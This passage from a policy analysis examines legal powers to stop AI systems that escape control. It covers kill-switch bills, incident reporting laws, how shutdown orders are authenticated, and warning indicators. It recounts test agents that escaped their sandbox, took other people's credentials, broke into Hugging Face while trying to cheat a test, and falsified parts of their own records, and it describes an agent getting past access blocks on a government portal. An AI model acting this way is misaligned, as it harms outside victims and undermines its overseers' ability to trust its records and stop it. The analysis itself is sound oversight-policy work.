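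*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposed a way to fill in the first two phases, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues developed the proposal in a later version, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026). They want Chinese regulators to make developers test advanced models for catastrophic risks and adopt frontier safety policies, in which a developer commits in advance to particular safety measures if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability. Writing the policy would be part of the prevention phase. Repeating the tests at set intervals would be part of the monitoring phase, to give warning of growing danger before an incident occurred.

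The proposal builds on existing work in China. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a framework with "yellow lines", which call for closer oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on developing or releasing a model. Its thresholds cover loss of control as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies pledged to test their models throughout their life cycle, and five more signed an updated version of the pledge in 2025. These pledges are voluntary, and outsiders cannot easily check whether companies keep them. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves but has not published the results.

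Zhang and colleagues compare their priorities to fire safety, saying they are more interested in fire-resistant buildings than in fire escapes. That is a reasonable choice for catastrophes, which they define as causing at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. But it does not cover most of what an official would need once an agent had escaped its operators' control. Like the draft scale for jailbreaks, the thresholds measure what a model can do, not whether its operators can still stop it.

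The proposal would still help officials decide whether to order a stop. If tests had already shown that a model could copy itself to other machines, officials would have a documented reason to act urgently when it ignored even one instruction. Without those results, they might spend the first day asking the developer what the model could do.

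## What a dedicated shutdown law would have to settle

The main American proposal for a shutdown power is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Officials would not have to find an attacker, an export or a foreign interest in the property first. But the bill has no provision on how long an order lasts, who permits a restart or who pays. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) also lists as unsettled who may use a kill switch, what it shuts off and when its use is justified.

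### An earlier bill and a rival one

California's legislature passed a bill with a shutdown requirement in 2024. S.B. 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would mainly have applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Developers would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown" of the training and of every copy they controlled. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed the ability to shut down the machines that customers were using for such models. The bill gave no official an emergency power to order a stop, although the state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous and that the bill might give the public a false sense of security.

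H.R. 9917 also has a $100 million test. It adds the emergency order but puts no duty on cloud operators. On 26 November 2026 the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Without a vote, the bill lapses and he must introduce it again. He will be well placed to do so, as he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in January. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on which AI proposals to adopt, and that President Trump resists anything that could hinder the industry.

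The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the Secretary of Commerce a different emergency power. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

### Which companies the law covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one; offers the system to others through a hosted service or similar means; and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

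The revenue condition could exempt the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. Read literally, the bill would not have covered Anthropic for that model until 2027 at the earliest. A court might count revenue from all of a company's large systems together. The Secretary must also update the definitions every year, so officials would have a chance to close the gap. Congress could avoid the problem by counting a company's total revenue from AI.

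The bill also seems to leave out models that a developer uses only internally, because it applies only to companies that offer the system to others. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is broader. Its definitions include any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the developer's revenue. An emergency order under the act could restrict the model's development and internal use as well as its release.

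Newsom's objection applies to both bills. A cheap agent that schedules power plants could do more damage than an expensive one that writes advertisements. Lawmakers could add a second test based on where a company uses a system, as the EU does for critical infrastructure.

### What triggers the power

The Secretary may issue an order under H.R. 9917 after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

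- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

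Unintended conduct is the only ground for action that must already have caused harm, so officials could act in the example case while the damage was still small. The agent is doing work that nobody assigned, which looks like an unintended goal if the cause is a hidden instruction or something the model picked up in training. An ordinary defect would be harder to cover, because a program stuck in a loop arguably has no goal. It is also unclear whether ignoring an instruction counts as "interference" with it. A simpler test would be whether the system is acting outside its limits and whether its operators can promptly stop it.

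In other respects the definition of a loss-of-control scenario is too broad. It would cover the unwanted purchase by OpenAI's Operator, even if the user could have stopped the agent at once. The main safeguard is that an order must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident.

All four kinds of covered incident exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Without an exclusion, any safety test that caught a model concealing something would count as a covered incident, and developers might run fewer tests. But the exclusion could also rule out both events that *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, gives as reasons for the bill. The attack on Hugging Face began in an OpenAI test, and Amazon's research on Fable 5, which led to the June order, may also count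 as structured testing. Officials could argue that OpenAI's test stopped being red-teaming when its agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing", so the attack could still be excluded. Congress could settle this by covering any test whose effects reach systems outside the test.

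The FRONTIER Act sets a much higher bar, an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, through listed kinds of conduct that include evading the developer's control. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a loss of control would be reportable even if it did no harm, but the government could act only on large events. Officials might therefore know about the agent in the example case but have to wait until a major blackout was foreseeable before acting.

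### Who decides

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of CISA and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. CISA is a reasonable choice because it works with critical infrastructure and already issues emergency directives to federal agencies, but CAISI, the government's main tester of advanced models, is in the Commerce Department. The bill does not set a time limit for the consultation or say who decides if one of these officials is unavailable. Both gaps could matter in the first hours of an emergency.

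CISA would also need people who can interpret a developer's technical evidence at short notice. In November, Representative Josh Gottheimer urged Congress to make sure the agency has enough staff, technology and money for its existing work, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senate appropriators have proposed more funding and protection for its staffing.

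Perez argues that supervising authorities and independent evaluators need an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends, because the developer will usually hold the best of it. H.R. 9917 lets officials subpoena testimony and documents, which is slower than access arranged in advance.

### What officials may order

Companies would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these, or another proportionate measure. When writing the rules for companies, the Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version. But the Secretary could decide not to require them, and a company that had never built a way to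 slow its system could not obey an order to slow it.

None of the four required abilities clearly includes cancelling tasks that an agent has already started or revoking its credentials. The Secretary could order these steps, but companies would have no express duty to prepare for them. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the capacity to stop an agent at every point where it can be halted. Deployers would have to be able to cut off its tools, and cloud operators would have to be able to disconnect its machines. More stopping points mean more opportunities for mistaken or malicious stops, so each would need its own rules on who may use it.

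After receiving an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and telemetry (the system's records of its own operation), notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site.

A company that disobeyed an emergency order would face a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day, compared with $2 million for other violations. These penalties require notice and a hearing, so they would not force a stop the same night. The maximum is also less than the average daily revenue of any company that takes in more than $7.3 billion a year. It would be faster for the Attorney General to ask a federal court to enforce the order. Under the FRONTIER Act, wilful disobedience could also bring up to 10 years in prison, according to the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk.

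H.R. 9917 excuses minor violations and technical defects if the company corrects them within 30 days of discovering them. This grace period is sensible for a late report but hard to defend for a shutdown mechanism that fails during an emergency.

### How sure officials need to be

Officials will often have to act before they know whether an alarm is real. Suppose that a stop costs C in any case, that a real event would cause harm H, and that the stop would avert a fraction e of that harm. If the probability of a real event is p, the expected cost of doing nothing is pH. The expected cost of stopping is C + p(1 − e)H, which is lower when:

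p > C / (eH)

If C is $200 million, H is $20 billion and e is 0.5, the threshold is $200 million divided by $10 billion, or 2 percent. These numbers are invented to show the method.

If officials always ordered a stop when the chance of a real event was exactly 2 percent, 49 of every 50 stops would be false alarms. The 50 stops would cost $10 billion, and the one against a real event would avert $10 billion of harm. Officials would therefore appear to have made a mistake almost every time, even though the policy made sense on average.

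The result changes if officials can also take milder measures. Suppose that slowing the system costs $10 million and averts a fifth of the harm. Slowing it is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.25 percent. A full stop costs $190 million more and averts another $6 billion, so it is better only above about 3.2 percent. Officials with a graduated set of measures can therefore act earlier, but they need stronger evidence to justify a full stop.

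The threshold also rises if the stop is less effective. If stopping the developer's servers would avert only 5 percent of the harm because copies existed elsewhere, officials would need a probability of 20 percent to justify stopping them.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the decision. Nobody has a record of similar events from which to estimate p, and officials may not know H to within a factor of ten. Waiting an hour might produce better evidence, but it might also let the agent do irreversible damage. The people harmed by a stop, such as patients at a hospital that loses a service, may not be the people it protects. Repeated false alarms could also make companies slower to obey and developers less willing to report problems.

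H.R. 9917 does not say how sure the Secretary must be that an incident has occurred. If a court required the Secretary to show that it was more likely than not, the standard would be 50 percent. That standard is not comparable to the 2 percent in the illustration, which is the chance of a disaster. Engineers may be almost certain that an agent is pursuing an unintended goal while thinking it has only a small chance of causing a disaster. A law could require good evidence that operators have lost control, then let officials choose a response according to the likely harm.

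### Proving that an order is genuine

A forged shutdown order would be an easy way to disrupt a company and everyone who relies on it. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer data to hackers who had forged emergency requests from the police. During a loss-of-control event, an AI agent with email access might also forge a message cancelling a real order. H.R. 9917 has no procedure for authenticating orders.

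The usual technical solution is a digital signature. An official signs the order with a secret key, and the company checks it with a matching public key that it received in advance. If anyone alters the order, the check fails. The order also needs a serial number and a time, so that nobody can reuse an old one. A valid signature shows only that someone used the key, so the company should also call the agency on a number agreed beforehand. A full shutdown could also require a second official's signature. An order to restart needs the same checks.

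These checks take time, and the agent may do harm while the company makes them. The law could require companies to take easily reversible steps at once, such as blocking new payments by the agent, but to complete the checks before shutting down a service that people depend on. Companies would also need a way to authenticate an order if email and telephones were not working.

### Reasons and review

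The US Constitution requires due process before the federal government deprives a company of property, which normally means notice and a hearing. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards if it is prompt. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a dangerous mine immediately, partly because the operator could ask for relief and get an answer within five days.

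H.R. 9917 follows a similar pattern. A company has 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary has five days to decide. If there is no decision, the petition fails. The order remains in force throughout, and the company can ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it within 60 days.

The 48-hour limit on petitions is a serious flaw because a company may need longer to work out what happened. If it proved on the third day that the alarm was false, it would be too late to petition. The Secretary could still lift the order voluntarily, but the bill gives no right to a new decision based on new evidence. It also gives customers no right to petition, even if they lose more from the shutdown than the developer does.

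The Secretary must send Congress a report that includes the determination behind the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not expressly require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. A company would struggle to contest an order within two days without knowing the evidence for it. The FRONTIER Act is better on this point. A final order requires a written finding, according to the *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. A provisional order can rest on a preliminary determination, but the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too imminent.

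Maldonado, in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, calls for similar protections and adds that, before restricting an American company's closed model, the government should show that the same capability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. This test makes sense for misuse, because users could switch to another model, but it is wrong for a loss of control. An agent that is disrupting an electricity grid does no less harm because other models could do the same.

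### Expiry and restart

An order under H.R. 9917 would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court set it aside. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the Secretary of Commerce can renew a final order. An expiry date makes officials justify keeping a company closed. But the danger may outlast the order, so a law needs both an expiry date and a power to renew on fresh evidence.

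Perez observes that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover how a system returns to use. Anthropic's models came back in stages after the company produced evidence about its new safeguards, but no law set out the stages or the standard of evidence. H.R. 9917 would not change this, though its requirement to preserve weights and telemetry would give investigators material to use in looking for a cause.

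A restart clause should say who decides, how quickly, and what the company has to show. The Secretary could decide within a fixed number of days of an application, with advice from testers who do not work for the developer. The company should show that it has dealt with any remaining tasks and credentials, and that its shutdown mechanism worked or has been repaired. Ideally, it would also have found the cause.

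The law must say whether a system stays off if nobody can find the cause of the fault. Keeping it off indefinitely would be safest but could destroy a business over one unexplained fault. A compromise would be to allow a limited restart, with few users and no access to critical infrastructure, and require new evidence at each stage. After the first few weeks, it would be fair to require the government to show why a restricted restart was still too dangerous.

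### Who pays for a stop

H.R. 9917 provides no compensation, and the Constitution probably would not require any. The government must pay when it takes private property for public use, but courts have often refused to apply this rule to emergencies and temporary restrictions. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court denied compensation for oil terminals that the US Army had destroyed in Manila to keep them from advancing Japanese forces. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. An AI developer that lost two weeks of revenue in a shutdown would have a weak claim, and its customers would have an even weaker one.

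The best argument for compensating companies is that it would encourage them to report problems. When the US Department of Agriculture orders a farmer to destroy a flock because of bird flu, it pays for the birds, which makes farmers more willing to report sick ones. Large poultry farms qualify only if they have a plan for keeping disease out. An AI law could likewise compensate developers for some of the direct costs of a false alarm, but only if they had reported promptly and maintained a working shutdown mechanism. A levy on the companies covered by the law could fund the payments, so taxpayers would not be insuring some of the world's richest firms. The money should not come out of CISA's budget, because the agency might then hesitate to issue a shutdown order.

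Protection from lawsuits would cost less and may matter more in the first hours. A company that breaks a contract because it obeyed a valid government order usually has a defence, but it cannot be sure a court will find the order valid. H.R. 9917 lacks the express protection that the Defense Production Act gives. Congress could add that protection and extend it to a cloud operator that disconnects machines in good faith at the Secretary's request.

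### Misuse, defenders and false confidence

Officials might use a shutdown power to punish a company they dislike. This concern is realistic, since a federal judge found in August that other government measures against Anthropic were unlawful retaliation. H.R. 9917 would be needlessly easy to abuse because it defines loss of control very broadly and has no expiry date. But officials have already used export controls to take two models out of use, without explaining the evidence in writing. A specific law could make such improvisation harder. Under the steel seizure case, a President who ignored a procedure that Congress had created for shutdowns would be in a weak legal position. Congress could strengthen this constraint by requiring officials to use the new procedure for any emergency shutdown of an AI system.

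Shutting down a model can also harm the people defending computer systems. Maldonado notes that defenders need the same ability to find vulnerabilities as attackers, and that British lawmakers said hospitals, companies and researchers were using Fable 5 when it went offline. If the danger comes from some of a model's users, officials can suspend those accounts and let trusted defenders keep access, much as Mythos 5 returned first to about 100 vetted American institutions. That would not be enough if the model itself were acting outside its operators' control, because it could be dangerous even with trustworthy users. Defenders would then need an earlier version or a different model, arranged beforehand. Maldonado regards such backups as a tax on productivity, but they are probably justified for critical services.

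Newsom's worry about a false sense of security is harder to answer. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports H.R. 9917, argues in the sponsors' announcement that developers able to shut down their agents will "deploy into higher-stakes markets". If he is right, the law could lead hospitals and power companies to use more agents, relying on a shutdown mechanism that nobody has used in an emergency. The bill requires CISA to verify an actual shutdown but does not expressly require drills before one. Regular tests, including some that CISA did not announce, would show whether a company's switch worked, but not how a more capable model might respond to it.

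### The bill in the example case

Critics can also argue that a law aimed at one company is a poor fit for an agent that runs in several places. The table assumes the developer meets the thresholds.

| Location | Whom the Secretary could order to act | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Developer's own servers | The developer | No express duty to prepare for cancelling tasks already started |
| (b) Another firm's cloud | The developer; usually not the cloud operator | No order to disconnect the machines if the developer's commands fail |
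| (c) Electricity company | The developer; not the electricity company | No duty on the company to have a fallback |
| (d) Server abroad | Nobody with control of the machine | The order has no effect on the copy |

At (b), the law would work as long as the developer could stop the agent remotely. If it could not, the Secretary would need the cloud operator to disconnect the machines, but renting out computers does not by itself make a company a covered entity. A cloud operator might qualify if it also sold access to the developer's model and earned at least $500 million a year from doing so, but those criteria are unrelated to its ability to stop the agent. The subpoena power is not limited to covered companies, so officials could demand the cloud operator's records, but they would have to rely on it to disconnect the machines voluntarily.

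S.B. 1047 would have handled this location better in one respect, because it would have required some cloud operators to maintain the means of a shutdown. Perez's proposal for emergency orders to infrastructure providers would supply the missing authority. The Secretary could then order the cloud operator to disconnect specific machines without proving that either company had broken a rule.

At (d), neither the foreign host nor the owner of the machine is likely to be a covered company. The bill allows investigations abroad only where "consistent with applicable law", so it would not authorise American officials to break into the machine. But if the agent gained access to its own weights without permission, that would count as a loss-of-control scenario, and the Secretary could order the developer to stop the original before it made more copies. The preserved telemetry might show where the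 first copy went.

Lieu referred to "advanced closed-weight models" when he explained the bill's urgency in *AI kill switch bill needs to be passed this year* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Maldonado likewise concludes that a shutdown power fully applies only to closed models that a company hosts, and she recommends evaluating open models before publication. The limit is not a reason to reject the bill, because most of the agent's work in the example case could be running at (a) and (b). Because of this limit, though, the Secretary needs a contact in the country where the copy is running, and the electricity company needs its own power to disconnect the agent.

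## Detecting, reporting and declaring an event

Officials can order a system stopped only after they learn that it is out of control. Government agencies do not routinely watch what runs inside a developer's data centre, so they would normally hear from the developer, an employee who speaks up, or someone the system has harmed. Officials learned of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face from the victim.

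### Who knew what in July 2026

The chronology below comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July.

| Date | OpenAI | Hugging Face and the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees agents under test exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Unaware |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a test of hacking ability, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | Unaware |
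| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken over the shared software store. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials | Unaware |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents soon reach the internet again | Unaware |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI does not notice | Hugging Face detects and stops the intrusion at about this time |
| 16 July | No known connection to the breach | Hugging Face announces that AI agents attacked it, that it does not know which model they used, and that it has told law enforcement |
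| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data | Source still unknown |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents misbehaving on OpenAI's own network | Source still unknown |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach, tells Hugging Face and starts shutting the tests down | Hugging Face learns the source |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public | |

OpenAI had reason to stop the tests at least twice before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. A stop on 27 June would have caused unusually little disruption, because ending an internal test would have cut off no customers. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things, so it is harder for staff on call to see when they start attacking the wrong ones. On 5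 July the responders recognised a serious compromise, but the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the messages between agents.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which examines models' written reasoning and tool use, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That warning would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and the 27 June alert reached people who let the test continue.

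Hugging Face detected the intrusion partly by using a language model to pick out suspicious signals in its security data. It then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried for this analysis refused, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, which it ran on its own machines. A government team investigating an AI agent's actions could meet the same refusals, so it would need a suitable model ready beforehand.

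Even with the records in hand, investigators did not quite agree on why the agents broke in. Hugging Face's later account, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the whole intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt agreed that the agents wanted to cheat, but concluded that they broke in mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked, not to steal answers (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). A legal trigger that depends on a system's goal, like one in H.R. 9917, would therefore be hard to apply in the first hours of an event.

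### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines reportedly got past repeated access blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service. According to the AI Incident Database, Australian officials said the agent had accessed non-public files and written files to an internal server, but that they knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI discovered the incident in August and notified the Australian government in September.

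The known harm was slight, but the delay was much longer than in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI did not know for more than six weeks that its agent had entered a government system, so it could not warn anyone. A single agent that looks like a persistent visitor to a website gives a security team far fewer signals to notice than hundreds of agents attacking one company over a weekend, and the website's owner may depend on the developer to recognise what happened.

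### Reporting duties and their deadlines

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report to the state.

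Neither law would clearly have required a report about Hugging Face. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that both laws, and Illinois's SB 315, define the reportable incident identically. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, starting at bodily injury. The remaining kind needs no injury, but it has three conditions:

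- the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring;
- this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour;
- the way it happened showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and not trying to make them deceive it. They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. They expected the condition about catastrophe to be the hardest to satisfy, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

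Mission Local reports that on 10 August Jonathan Snow, a Cal OES official, told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The most relevant evidence came sixteen days later, when Wijk and colleagues published evidence that agents had falsified parts of their own records. This strengthens the argument that the agents deceived their developer, but whether the attack met the condition about catastrophe remains as doubtful as before.

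Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authority in the country concerned about a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did. It must report no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died, or two days if the incident has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report first. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving general-purpose models.

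The table counts from 20 July for Hugging Face and treats the RAISE Act as if it had already been in force.

| Rule | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No report, according to Cal OES; otherwise due by 4 August | Probably no report, because nobody was hurt and the agent is not known to have deceived OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | Same definition; if it applied, due by 23 July | Same definition, so probably no report |
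| Article 73 | No report, because the agents were not a high-risk system on the EU market | No report, because the research agent was probably not high-risk and the incident was in Australia |
| EU Code of Practice | Arguably due by 25 July | Doubtful |

None of these deadlines would have brought the Hugging Face news out sooner, since OpenAI told the public one day after it made the connection. Starting the clock earlier could have made a big difference. If the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July had itself been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

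Starting the reporting period at discovery also gives developers a reason not to look for misbehaviour, because a company that does not look has nothing to report. In the Medicare case, the period would not have begun until August. Legislators could require developers to monitor their agents, including those being tested, and could start the period when a developer has enough information to suspect an incident.

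If a broader duty made developers report every agent that strayed, officials might overlook the dangerous one among hundreds of trivial cases. A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Arnold and Llerena argue that the law can cover more events because state reports need little more than a date and a short summary. They suggest that a developer still containing an incident could send a simple notice and provide the details later. OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

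### Reports to agencies that cannot act

Arnold and Llerena's other main criticism is that reports may go to a state agency with limited authority, so that society bears the burden of reporting but gets little benefit. Cal OES is such an agency. It coordinates disaster response, but SB 53 does not give it the power to stop a model. According to the text on Counsel Stack, the law allows the office to pass reports to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but it must weigh risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security when it does. It has no duty to forward even an urgent report. Arnold and Llerena add that some state laws restrict sharing what developers disclose about models they use internally.

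Forwarding every report to Washington would solve only part of the problem, because federal officials have better access to intelligence and technical experts but also lack a general shutdown power. The EU connects reports to action more directly by giving an authority that receives a report under Article 73 seven days to take appropriate measures, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system.

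An agency that cannot order a stop can still warn people. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents being tested had used other people's Hugging Face credentials as early as May, although OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. If someone had investigated the unauthorised internet access at the time and told Hugging Face, the company could have watched for similar activity. A useful warning requires little authority, as with Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which advised all users to replace their credentials as a precaution.

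Companies can also report an event to police and prosecutors. Hugging Face went to law enforcement, and iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say the FBI knew of the attack well before OpenAI noticed its own part in it. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Investigators can collect evidence and look for a culprit, but the FBI has no standing responsibility to decide whether an AI developer has lost control of its system.

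### Warning indicators

Officials might not have to wait for a report if they knew what to watch for. The Institute for Security and Technology has adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts list indicators, which are behaviours that would suggest a coming loss of control, and then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours. The institute proposes seven indicators:

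- scheming, in which a system secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to comply;
- manipulation of people, or coordination with other AI systems to get around human control;
- deception;
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as accounts or permissions;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a goal that worked in training causes harm in a new situation;
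- drift, a gradual weakening of a system's safe behaviour after release.

Warning levels run from 0, where nobody has observed any indicators, to 5, where control mechanisms have failed and harm is widespread. At level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. At level 2 they also appear in ordinary use as isolated incidents, and at level 3 they form a consistent pattern there. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm.

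The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. The agents coordinated with one another, took resources they had no right to, falsified records and harmed another company, which matches most of level 4. But they were in a controlled test, which points to level 1. The scale combines where a behaviour occurs with how serious it is, so it doesn't clearly classify a test that harms an outside company. A better rule would treat any test that reaches systems outside it as a real-world incident.

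The levels also describe the state of AI in general, so they are more useful for deciding how much to prepare than for declaring a particular event. The institute found that all seven indicators had already occurred somewhere by February 2026. Another occurrence of one of them therefore cannot be enough to declare an emergency, because the emergency would then never end.

For a particular event, officials would do better to focus on what they can observe without judging a system's intentions. Unauthorised resource acquisition is the most promising of the seven. Two engineers can agree within minutes that there is an administrator account nobody remembers creating, or a connection from a machine that should have no internet access. Such signs appeared inside OpenAI weeks before the break-in. Scheming and goal misgeneralisation usually take longer to establish, because someone has to work out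 what the system was trying to achieve.

### Evidence that others hold or the system has altered

OpenAI limited what outside investigators of the July attack could examine and report. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, came from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. Their remit excluded OpenAI's own detection and response, and the company could remove non-public information from their report.

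The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report. OpenAI also invited them back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. But the researchers acknowledge that they knew a serious investigation might make developers less willing to invite outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the evidence would have less reason to worry about being invited again.

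According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a thorough independent inquiry would need complete records, interviews with staff, a search of the training data for similar incidents, and the ability to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. No government could obtain all of that in a morning, but it could ask for much less, such as where the system is running, which credentials it holds, what instructions it has ignored and who has tried to stop it. METR suggests that narrower first investigations could establish basic facts more quickly.

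The system may also have changed the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 percent of the records they assessed. All the changes they saw were small, but an official who receives records from the developer would not know which ones to distrust. There was also so much material that the researchers had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

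The best protection is to compare records that different organisations keep. An agent that can alter the records of its actions on one company's machines will find it harder to make matching changes in a victim's logs and a cloud operator's billing records. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the July mystery by comparing what each had found. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, and its own investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

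Evidence also needs protection because well-meaning repairs can destroy it. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The American reporting laws have no similar rule, and H.R. 9917 would require preservation only after an order. OpenAI voluntarily kept the contents of the compromised software store on 5 July.

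### Reporting, declaring and ordering

A report gives officials information. A declaration is an official finding that an event is under way, and it may activate plans, money or legal powers. An order tells a particular company to do something. A developer should report a reasonable suspicion, since a mistaken report does little harm. A declaration should require good evidence of a loss of control, and an order also requires weighing the likely harms.

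No American law names an official who can declare a loss-of-control event. The nearest existing power may come from a 2021 law that lets the Secretary of Homeland Security declare a "significant incident" affecting computer systems. The incident must be likely to cause demonstrable harm, for instance to national security, the economy or public health, and likely to exceed what ordinary resources can handle. The definition does not require a human attacker, so it could cover an AI agent acting on its own. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, puts CISA in charge of coordinating technical help and makes extra money available. Unlike H.R. 9917, the law does not let the Secretary order a private company to stop anything.

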